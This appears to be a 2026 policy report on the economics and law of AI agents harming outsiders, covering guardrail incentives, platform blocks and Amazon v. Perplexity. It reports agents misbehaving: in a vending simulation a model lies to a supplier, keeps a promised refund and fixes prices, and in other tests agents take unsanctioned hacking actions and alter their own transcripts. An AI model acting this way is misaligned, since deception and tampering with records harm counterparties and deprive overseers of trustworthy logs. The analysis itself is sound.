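Nobody has published a comparable record of agents cheating real trading partners. The best evidence comes from simulations, especially Andon Labs' Vending-Bench test, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model emails suppliers, sets prices and handles complaints. The suppliers and customers are also simulated, so no real person loses money.

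In February 2026, Andon Labs published a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model told a customer that it would refund her for a faulty item, then decided to keep the $3.50. To get a better price, it falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them. In a version with several competing agents, it also organised an agreement with rival machines to fix prices. It finished with more money than any model before it.

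There are two good reasons to be cautious about this result. The instructions rewarded profit and set no limits on how to make it, and Andon Labs thought it likely that Claude had worked out that it was in a simulation. The AISI experiments weaken the second reason, because a model's belief that its targets were simulated often rested on poor reasoning there. The first reason is stronger, since a sensible business would tell its agent to pay refunds. But a hurried owner might write only "maximise profit", and would then see a healthy balance and no sign of the missing refunds. A customer owed $3.50 would have little reason to pursue it.

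### Why people heard so late

Neither the police nor Services Australia knew that anything had happened, and the delays began with operators that didn't know either.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach, which it found in a retrospective search. Anthropic also searched retrospectively, first scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during hacking tests. That search missed a set of transcripts, including the one from January, which Anthropic found only while gathering material for outside reviewers. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. AISI was quick mainly because an alarm went off while the tests were still running.

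Affected parties didn't always hear about a problem soon after it was found. In the clearest example, OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after recording the problem internally. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what its agent had done, but it could have sent a brief early warning, such as "One of our agents found a serious flaw in your reporting page, and we're still investigating."

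The records themselves can also be unreliable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another research group. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found agents researching how to tamper with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tools returned. An operator that relies only on an agent's records could therefore unknowingly give a victim false information.

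Both the Hugging Face staff and the open-source maintainer caught the problem without waiting for the operator. Relying on targets to detect attacks works when the attack is easy to notice or the target has good defences. It wouldn't help the owner of a small website, who probably has nobody monitoring the server overnight.

### How often does this happen?

These cases show that agents can harm outsiders in several ways, some of which begin with a harmless request. They don't give a rate of harm per task.

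The AISI test comes closest, because it has a known number of attempts. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The overall rate is not a good estimate for everyday tasks such as booking a hotel, because these agents were trying to solve a difficult hacking challenge with their filters off. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules.

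Anthropic's search found only four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, but that isn't a usable rate of harm either. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents in them probably had no outsider to harm. The search also covered Anthropic's own testing and training, not its customers' use.

Suppose 3 million people prompt Muse each week and each set it ten tasks. If one task in a million seriously harms an outsider, that's 30 people a week, and at one in a thousand it's 30,000. The published incidents are consistent with either rate. In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. That is mildly reassuring, but Muse and dots hadn't launched yet, and victims of small harms often don't know that an agent was responsible.

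The cases also give a skewed picture of who causes harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI dominate the list partly because they searched their logs and published what they found. An operator that never checks its logs will have no recorded incidents, so the cases are not evidence that leading laboratories run more dangerous agents than everyone else.

These incidents do show that a company with a safety team can still fail to prevent harm. OpenAI had monitoring, and its staff saw some of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. The companies' best reply is that the systems involved weren't finished products. OpenAI argues in its report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That's plausible, and it means the incidents provide little evidence of how well those guardrails work.

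But it also means that well-known, well-staffed organisations were running agents with key safeguards off. These agents reached real websites by accident or, in AISI's case, over a connection left open on purpose. The websites' operators could not tell the agents from the same companies' properly guarded products.

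## Why do operators spend too little on protecting others?

Guardrails cost the operator money, because someone has to build the software that checks an agent's actions and every check uses computing time. They can also make the agent less useful to the operator, because an overly strict check blocks legitimate work. For example, commercial models' safety filters stopped Hugging Face's staff from analysing the attack on their own company. If a guardrail protects strangers, however, most of the benefit goes to people who pay the operator nothing.

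### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose an operator spends x dollars a month on guardrails, and its agents then do 100/(1+x) dollars of expected harm to other people each month. Without guardrails, the expected harm is $100 a month. The first dollar halves it to $50, but each further dollar prevents less.

The operator bears a share s of this harm, through compensation, fines or lost business, and other people bear the rest. The operator therefore wants to minimise

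x + 100s/(1+x)

The operator should keep spending on guardrails until one more dollar saves it exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative, 1 − 100s/(1+x)², to zero gives (1+x)² = 100s. If s is 1% or less, it spends nothing.

| Share of harm the operator bears | Spending on guardrails | Expected harm | Operator's total cost | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $10 | $19 | $19 |
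| 4% | $1 | $50 | $3 | $51 |
| 1% | $0 | $100 | $1 | $100 |

Even an operator that bears all of the harm would stop spending at $9 and leave some harm unprevented, because a tenth dollar of guardrails would prevent only 91 cents of harm. If an operator that bears only 4% of the harm raised its spending from $1 to $9, it would spend $8 more and save only $1.60, leaving it $6.40 worse off. Everyone else would be $38.40 better off. An operator doesn't need to be malicious to refuse to spend the extra $8, and a competitor that refuses can charge less.

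A share as low as 4% is plausible. Suppose one victim in five realises that an agent caused the harm, and one in five of those finds the operator and gets full compensation. The traveller who lost a room to the teacher's agent doesn't realise that an agent was responsible. Scott Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him, but its operator was anonymous. Some operators also couldn't afford to pay damages.

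In this example, operators' behaviour would improve a lot even if they paid for only part of the harm they cause. For shares above 1%, harm equals 10/√s, where s is the operator's share, so raising that share from 4% to 16% halves the harm from $50 to $25.

The number of agents also matters, though the example holds it fixed. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company deciding how much AI to deploy when a security breach would also hurt outsiders. The total damage is (1+e) times the company's own loss, so e is 24 for a company that bears 4% of the total. Such a company may deploy more AI than is best for society and protect that AI too little. *Delegation Rights* (2026) finds a similar gap for agents that operate their users' accounts, where the agent's provider gives only partial weight to reducing risk.

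Nobody has published figures for what operators spend on protecting outsiders, or for how much harm each dollar prevents, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. Some protections are cheap, such as limiting how often an agent reloads a page. Weak incentives don't explain every failure, since agents acted against real people even in tests run by AISI, which doesn't compete for customers.

### Why buyers don't pay for guardrails they can't see

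An operator could recover the cost of better guardrails by charging customers more, but only if customers can tell that the guardrails are better.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show what can go wrong. In a dollar version of his example, the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does. Every car could therefore be sold at a price that benefits both sides. However, only the owners know which cars are good, so all cars sell at one price.

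At $10,000, only owners who value their cars at $10,000 or less will sell. These cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $6,000, owners of the better cars won't sell, and the average car still for sale is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. At every price, the average car for sale is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold. Real markets rarely collapse completely, but the presence of bad cars can still keep good ones off the market.

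Suppose two companies sell booking agents for $20 a month, and one spends $9 per customer on guardrails. If the teacher can't tell the agents apart, she won't pay extra for the careful one, and the company selling it makes less money. Websites have the same difficulty. An operator that halves the number of pages its agents load improves the reputation of agents in general, but a site that can't recognise those agents will treat them no better than anyone else's.

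The problem is worse with agents than with cars. Someone who buys a defective car suffers for it and eventually discovers the defect. But a limit on page loads mainly helps websites, so the teacher might not pay for it even if she could inspect it. Better labels would therefore help only with the guardrails that buyers value.

Labels can work for that narrower purpose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 330 people each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could hand any decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. In one version, six of the ten systems were bad, so a random choice had a 40% chance of being good. Some participants also saw accuracy scores. All four good systems scored well, but so did two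 bad ones, giving a high-scoring system a 67% chance of being good.

This imperfect information helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But even participants who could identify the good systems with certainty gave them only about 58% of the decisions. The experiment also used fixed prices and simulated sellers, so it couldn't test whether good sellers leave the market. Participants who chose badly lost their own money rather than a stranger's.

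In theory, sellers should reveal their quality voluntarily. The best seller publishes its results, the second best follows so that buyers don't group it with the worse ones, and eventually only the worst stays silent. This works only if buyers can check the claims and disclosure is free. In practice, Erlei and colleagues note, sellers often publish the flattering results and omit the others or make them hard to find.

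### What companies disclosed about 30 agents

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked what companies had made public about 30 prominent agents by December 31, 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could act with little supervision, needed no programming skill, and either attracted wide public interest or had a major company behind them. Thirteen were business tools, twelve were chat products, and five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen.

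The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent using documents, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a published report on safety and testing) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

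Some of the nine agents may have had guardrails, and some of the 25 companies may have done safety testing, without disclosing it. The Index uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something didn't exist. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside firm try to break into its business agents but didn't publish the method or the results. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the situation as "dangerously lagging", which fairly describes disclosure but doesn't measure safety.

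Documented guardrails, on the other hand, may not work. Pirch and colleagues found serious weaknesses even in agents whose makers had advertised security as a main aim. Readers therefore can't tell from the Index how many of the 30 agents were dangerous.

For Akerlof's argument, however, disclosure is the right thing to measure, because buyers can't reward a company for safety tests they never hear about. The Index supports his premise that much of the quality is hidden from buyers. It doesn't show that buyers would have paid more for safer agents, or that careful companies went out of business. The fullest safety reporting came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which are not being driven from the market.

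The Index also predates Muse and dots. Meta and OpenAI have since described those products' guardrails in some detail, so some of the counts may be better today.

### Why checking may fall further behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the problem will grow as agents get cheaper. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of checking the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge push the first cost down quickly. The second depends on people, and in their model it equals

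expert's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience

Checking takes little effort when an error shows up at once, as with a program that won't run, but much more when the error stays hidden, as with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took up to 54 days to document.

A company uses an agent when that costs less than paying a person, and checks the agent's work when its checking budget allows. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company can profit from using unchecked agents on these tasks if it expects to lose less from failures than it would spend on checking. Others bear any further losses.

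In the model, the amount of bad output equals the volume of agent work, times the share that nobody reliably checks, times a measure of how far the agents have drifted from what people want. For example, 1,000 units of work, half of it unchecked, with a drift of 20%, produce 100 units of bad output. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad output looks like good work until something fails.

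The company then chooses its checking budget by adding the cost of checking to the price it must pay for bad output. This has the same form as the worked example, with the price in place of s. Checking becomes more worthwhile when the price is higher or there are more agents, and less urgent when the agents behave better. As the price approaches zero, checking falls to the lowest feasible level. Catalini and colleagues say this is roughly the present situation, in which the risk "remains unpriced".

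The conclusion depends on the paper's core model, which takes wages and the checking budget as given, although the paper acknowledges that liability and insurance could raise the budget. The model also treats expert checking as scarce and slow to expand. That's reasonable for judging complicated software, but dealing with many harms to outsiders doesn't require an expert. An ordinary program can count page loads or cancel five surplus hotel reservations.

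A third assumption is that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the two share blind spots. The model includes a large penalty for this, but its size isn't based on measurement. AISI's replays offer some support for the assumption. Models from several companies attacked real-looking targets after similarly poor reasoning, so a monitor built on one of them might judge another's attack acceptable. On the other side, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, far more than its staff could have read, and found real incidents.

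The paper therefore gives a plausible reason why operators underspend, but doesn't estimate by how much. Its "Trojan Horse" category also includes damage to the company that uses the agent, such as hidden flaws in the company's own software, so it doesn't measure only harm to outsiders.

### How far reputation helps

Companies have reasons to be careful even without courts or regulators. Akerlof pointed out that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Meta and OpenAI have valuable brands, and a public rebuke from a prime minister is bad for their business.

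But most of the people harmed in the previous section's cases weren't customers, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere. A guesthouse owner, for example, can't cancel the teacher's subscription. Reputation protects the owner only if the teacher hears about the harm and cares enough to switch, even though the agent is still saving her money.

Reputational pressure also depends on knowing who the operator is. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it first published its account, and an anonymous person running OpenClaw has no public reputation to lose. Concern for reputation can even discourage a well-known company from investigating, because searching its logs and publishing what it finds brings bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish, so they evidently saw some value in candour or some risk in being found out later.

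### What business customers ask for

A large company buying agents can question suppliers more closely than the teacher can. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a supplier that sells an AI model to competing businesses. These businesses lose money when the model causes accidents, so a safer model is worth more to them and the supplier can negotiate a higher fee. This gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even if accidents never hurt its reputation. It may still invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit.

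The Index fits this account fairly well. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects customer data. Business customers commonly ask for such audits. But 16 agents had no clear statement about how they access websites or handle tests meant to block bots, and 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties that they were AI. Six identified themselves to websites as ordinary browsers and connected from home or local internet addresses. However, Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against prompt injection, which protect paying users, for only seven agents. Companies may therefore document safety poorly in general, not just safety for strangers.

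Business customers protect outsiders when they would be held responsible for the harm. A hotel chain will insist that its agent keep guests' details private, because guests would blame the chain for a leak. It has much less reason to ask how many pages the agent loads on a competitor's website. It can also happen that neither the customer nor the company supplying the agent takes responsibility. Seven of the 13 business products in the Index offered guardrails for customers to set up but documented no sandboxing, so outsiders' safety depended partly on settings the customer might never configure.

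### When the user gets hurt too

Guardrails protect outsiders most reliably when they also protect the user. The operator in the earlier example bears 4% of the harm to others and spends $1 on guardrails. Suppose those guardrails also reduce harm to users, which would be $21 a month without them. The operator bears all of the harm to users because unhappy users leave. Now (1+x)² = 4 + 21 = 25, so it spends $4, and harm to outsiders falls from $50 to $20. Defences against prompt injection work like this, because they protect the teacher as well as her friends.

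Wasted resources can have a similar effect. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models companies whose agents divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, such as gaming a test. In the model, diversion reduces the company's profit but also lowers wages. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives an agent that puts some weight on profit a reason to divert less.

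This discipline weakens when diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, because such a loss cuts the return on useful work by more than it cuts the agent's reward from diversion. Each investor also treats the risk as something it can't change, so companies may build more AI capacity than is best for society. Pinter cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of agents harming another firm. In Pinter's model, if all companies spend more on checking without reducing their AI capacity, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to checking can do better. Pinter's central estimates imply fairly little diversion for now, but they rest on parameter values suggested by AI models, not on observed behaviour.

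This protection disappears when the user gains from the harm. Reserving six rooms gives the teacher more choice, and in Andon Labs' simulation, not paying a customer a $3.50 refund left the business with more money. An operator that made its agent release the spare rooms or pay the refund would be selling some of its customers a product that makes them less money.

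## Why do platforms shut agents out, and may they?

Suppose a visit from a guarded agent earns a booking site $2 on average, because some of these visits end in a sale. A visit from an unguarded agent costs the site $6 in server time, disputed orders and support calls. Out of every 100 agent visits, 60 come from guarded agents, but the site's owner can't tell which ones.

If the owner lets every agent in, the 60 good visits bring in $120 and the other 40 cost $240, for a loss of $120. Blocking every agent costs nothing, so the owner blocks them all. The operators who paid for guardrails lose access because of the ones who didn't, and their users can't book rooms that the owner would have been glad to sell them. In general, if p is the guarded share, the average visit is worth

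2p − 6(1 − p) dollars

which is negative whenever p is below 75%.

Now suppose guarded agents carry a mark that the site can check. If unguarded agents can't copy it, the owner admits the 60 marked visits and earns $120. Each visit with a faked mark costs the owner $6, so the $120 is gone once half of the unguarded agents can fake the mark.

| Owner's policy | Guarded visits admitted | Unguarded visits admitted | Result per 100 visits |
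|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 60 | 40 | −$120 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Admit marked agents, no fakes | 60 | 0 | $120 |
| Admit marked agents, half of the unguarded ones fake it | 60 | 20 | $0 |

A mark is worth less when few careful operators use it. If only 30 of the 60 guarded visits carry a mark, the owner earns at most $60, and the losses from ten fake marks would cancel that out.

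The main argument for standards is that they give operators a reason to protect strangers. In the previous section's example, an operator that spent more on this protection gained very little. When sites admit only marked agents, an operator that skimps on guardrails loses access to sites its users want to visit.

For a bank, if an unguarded visit costs $600 instead of $6, admitting everyone is profitable only when at least 99.7% of visits are guarded. Even with a mark and 60% of visits guarded, the bank would lose money if more than one in 200 unguarded agents could fake the mark.

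### The blocks of autumn 2026

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on September 20, twelve days after its launch. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the assistant entirely, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*), but Meta refused. Muse users who try to shop on Amazon now get an automatic message about access by an unauthorised agent (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot (2026, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*).

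The banks followed in October. On an October 13 earnings call, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let outside agents operate inside customers' accounts. Two days later, the brokerage Charles Schwab disclosed that it was blocking agents that try to log in as its clients. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) also reports similar limits at Citigroup and Bank of America.

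Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets for their users, and the review site Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge.

### Security reasons

Banks have the most obvious security case for shutting agents out. A customer's password gives access to everything in the account, and money sent to the wrong person can be hard to get back. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, describes worries about credentials, permissions and financial data.

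There's little public evidence that agents have misused bank accounts. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that some agents reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. But a bank doesn't need to wait for a proven loss before blocking agents if one bad transfer would cost it more than it earns from hundreds of harmless visits.

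The only figures come from Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, who says the company sees a given agent try to log in 30 to 50 times in a typical week. That's very few for a company with tens of millions of accounts, and Wurster takes it as a sign that clients don't want to give agents their passwords. Schwab may also be counting only the agents it recognises and missing those that work in clients' own browsers.

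Schwab does allow some AI in its accounts. Cohen reports that some clients already trade through language models, on condition that Schwab controls the login and the software can't move money. Schwab also gives Anthropic's product for financial advisers read-only access. These official connections work as a crude version of the mark, since Schwab knows which company's software is connecting and limits what it can do.

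The brokerage Robinhood went much further in May, when it announced that customers could connect outside agents that trade shares and make card purchases without asking for approval each time. Two brokerages considered much the same danger and reached opposite conclusions, so the danger alone doesn't determine what a careful company should do.

### Commercial reasons

Yelp's policy is the most clearly commercial. On July 24 Yelp licensed its reviews, photos and business information to OpenAI for use in ChatGPT, and seventeen days later the two companies added table bookings (PPC Land, 2026). Giving everyone else's agents free access would make such licences harder to sell. Paying for data doesn't make an agent safer, although its operator does at least have to sign a contract under its own name.

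Amazon's motives are mixed. It earns money from advertisements that a shopper sees and an agent may ignore. Holmes and McLaughlin note in *Why Expedia Won’t Fight ChatGPT’s Travel Ambitions* that shopping agents could threaten this revenue, and that the travel company Expedia has chosen not to resist them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent. Perplexity argued in court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

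Perplexity has an interest in saying so, but its accusation fits the way Amazon makes money, and in that lawsuit Amazon struggled to document the security risk. Amazon's worries about Muse may still be sincere. Muse is a different product, which browses from Meta's own computers, and a shop can worry about both fraud and advertising.

Schwab also has commercial reasons to shut agents out. Cohen reports that fear of Muse sent Schwab's shares down more than 6% in a single session, and Schwab had just introduced its own AI assistant, Charley. Delta might be worried about mistaken bookings, or it might prefer customers to see its offers of better seats. A traveller whose agent can't book a ticket can't tell which reason applies.

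A rough way to tell whether a platform shuts agents out for security or commercial reasons is to ask what would get an agent admitted. If better guardrails would be enough, the reason is probably security. It is more likely commercial if the platform would accept payment, or if nothing would get the agent admitted while the company's own assistant gets in freely.

### Accidental blocks

Platforms sometimes block agents without having decided to. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists mistaking agents for scrapers as one cause of blocking, along with security measures and deliberate bans. Hosted agents easily fail checks designed around human behaviour.

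Users have complained that their agents no longer work on Cars.com and Amtrak. The Verge suggests such companies could be quietly blocking agents. They could also have updated their bot filters without thinking about personal agents, which would look the same to the user.

Accidental blocks should be the easiest to fix, because the site's owner would have welcomed the visit. They also give operators a reason to disguise their agents, because a filter may block an agent that identifies itself but miss a disguised one. A mark that identifies an agent gives its operator a reason to be open only if sites let marked agents in.

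### Is a blocked agent a blocked customer?

Meta responds to the blocks by arguing that a shop that blocks an agent also blocks a customer. The argument has some merit, because Muse goes to a shop when somebody wants to buy something there, and the shop may lose the sale if it blocks Muse.

But the reply treats every agent visit as the $2 kind. *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) observes that an agent does things its customer would not. The teacher in Ohio, for example, would never reload a guesthouse's page every ten minutes for a week.

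Users may also visit a site themselves if it blocks their agents. Suppose half of the blocked agents' users do this at the booking site, and each visit is worth $2 to the site. Blocking all 100 agents then earns the site $100 instead of nothing, and admitting them all is better only when at least 87.5% are guarded. A company whose customers will make this effort can therefore block agents more freely than a small shop whose customers would not.

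Amazon may think its customers are loyal enough to keep buying from it even if it shuts agents out. But Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has opened its network of storefronts to agents. If people come to prefer shopping through agents, these companies will get some of the orders that Amazon refuses.

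### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A site's owner generally doesn't need a court's permission to refuse an agent's requests. The harder legal question is whether the owner can take legal action against a company whose agent keeps sending them. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on this.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser carries these out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

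Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't welcome in the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to use an identifying line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon says in its complaint that Comet instead used the line belonging to Google's Chrome browser, as the legal-technology company HaystackID reports. On October 31, 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop, and it sued four days later.

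It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win a civil claim under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer
- without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do
- and thereby obtained information from a protected computer
- causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

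The CFAA also carries criminal penalties, which later mattered a good deal.

### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. She had to weigh how likely Amazon was to win, whether it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, which side the order would hurt more, and the public interest.

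Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court ruling against a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place and kept operating on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, the teacher can give an agent her Amazon password, but her permission isn't enough once Amazon has refused. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) describes the decision the same way.

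The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Chesney delayed the order for seven days (PPC Land, 2026). By March 17 two appeal judges had suspended it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026), so the ban was in force only briefly, if at all.

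### The August reversal

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel.

Chesney had concentrated on whether Amazon allowed the visits, while Smith asked who was making them. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read that word as meaning a person or a company. It held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so only Perplexity or the user could count as accessing Amazon's computers.

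The panel took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision in which the word refers to entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a folder or database (SCC Online, 2026). The user's browser entered Amazon's system. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, which didn't amount to entry. The panel based its account of how Comet works largely on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and several other organisations.

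Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a buyer's address. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Amazon's comparison seems more accurate, since the Assistant chooses where to click as well as filling in forms. But the panel didn't need to choose between the comparisons, because even a very capable shopping assistant might connect to Amazon only through the customer's browser.

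The older cases didn't fit well either. In *Power Ventures*, the court mostly discussed authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court found that the maker of a browser extension had not accessed Meta's computers, because the extension collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

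The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for sending an agent into their own accounts.

The panel rejected the California claim for the same reason. That law also covers people who *cause* access, but the panel took the user to be the person causing it.

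Finally, the panel found Amazon's evidence of harm abstract. HaystackID reports that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company claimed. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes this line and reports that on September 10 the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider.

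The case is now back in Chesney's court, apparently without a further ruling by early December. The appeal judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The law firm ZwillGen notes in its *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) that the judges didn't decide whether the visits were authorised or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. Amazon could still bring better evidence.

### Contract claims and the risk to users

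A website's terms of service are a contract with the people who use it. In a footnote, the panel said that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms. Amazon could forbid customers from sending agents to its site and close the accounts of those who do.

A platform can win on a contract claim even when its hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling in 2022 that let it collect public information from LinkedIn. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

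Such a claim is most useful against a company that has accepted the site's terms and has money. It makes little sense against the teacher, because a guesthouse would spend far more on a lawyer than it lost to her agent's 1,008 page loads. Amazon could afford to sue its own customers, but it would probably lose more in goodwill than it gained from the suit.

The ruling does leave those customers more exposed, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, a platform that has clearly refused agents might claim that the *user* lacked authorisation. The legal scholar Eric Goldman raises this worry in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The panel's concern about criminalising users suggests that judges would be reluctant to accept such a claim, but the panel didn't rule it out.

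Site owners might also sue for trespass to chattels, which here means wrongful interference with their servers. In California, the owner generally has to show that an agent's visits damaged the servers or interfered with how they worked. One agent would rarely do that, but a thousand agents run by one operator might.

### Technical blocking

The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity but didn't order Amazon to let anyone in. Amazon blocked Muse ten days after the court refused to reconsider. As the law stands, platforms may shut agents out by technical means, though this doesn't settle who ought to have that power.

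The law is less clear when an agent gets around the block. *Van Buren* treats access as gates that are either up or down, and Ropes & Gray suggests that the CFAA gives most protection to data behind a real barrier, such as a login. A ban in the terms of service is a weaker barrier than a system that rejects the agent. But a user can log in to her own account, and the appeal judges did not need to decide whether Amazon can let her in while shutting out her agent.

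### Hosted agents

The ruling concerned an agent in the user's own browser. Muse runs on a separate machine in Meta's cloud, so when it opens a shop's page, Meta's computers contact the shop's. Perplexity's servers didn't do this. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that don't pass through the user's computer carry more legal risk.

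Meta could still win. Goldman compares the problem with the *Cablevision* case, in which a company let customers record television programmes on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. Meta could argue that Muse's users press the button too. Amazon could answer that nobody presses a button for each page, and that Meta's model decides which pages to open. The Ninth Circuit expressly said that the result could differ if a developer has more control over its agent.

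The distinction follows the wording of the CFAA, but it has little to do with harm. A guesthouse's server has to handle 1,008 page loads whether they come from a laptop or a data centre. The same OpenAI dot might count as the user's tool while it works on her laptop. An hour later, when it works from the cloud, it might count as OpenAI visiting the site.

It also gives operators that want to avoid liability under the CFAA a reason to run their agents in the user's browser, even though that design gives websites less information.

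## How can an agent show who answers for it and what it may do?

A mark like the one in the booking-site example could show several things. When the teacher's agent asks a Lisbon guesthouse for a room, the owner might want to know which company runs the agent and will deal with complaints. The owner might also want to know whether the teacher authorised a booking, for which dates and up to what price. It would also help to know how the agent behaves, for instance that it never reloads a page more than once an hour.

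Each claim needs its own evidence. A company can use a cryptographic key to show that a request came from it, and the teacher can sign a permission. Neither the key nor the signature shows that the agent's guardrails are working, because that takes evidence about the software itself.

### One signed request

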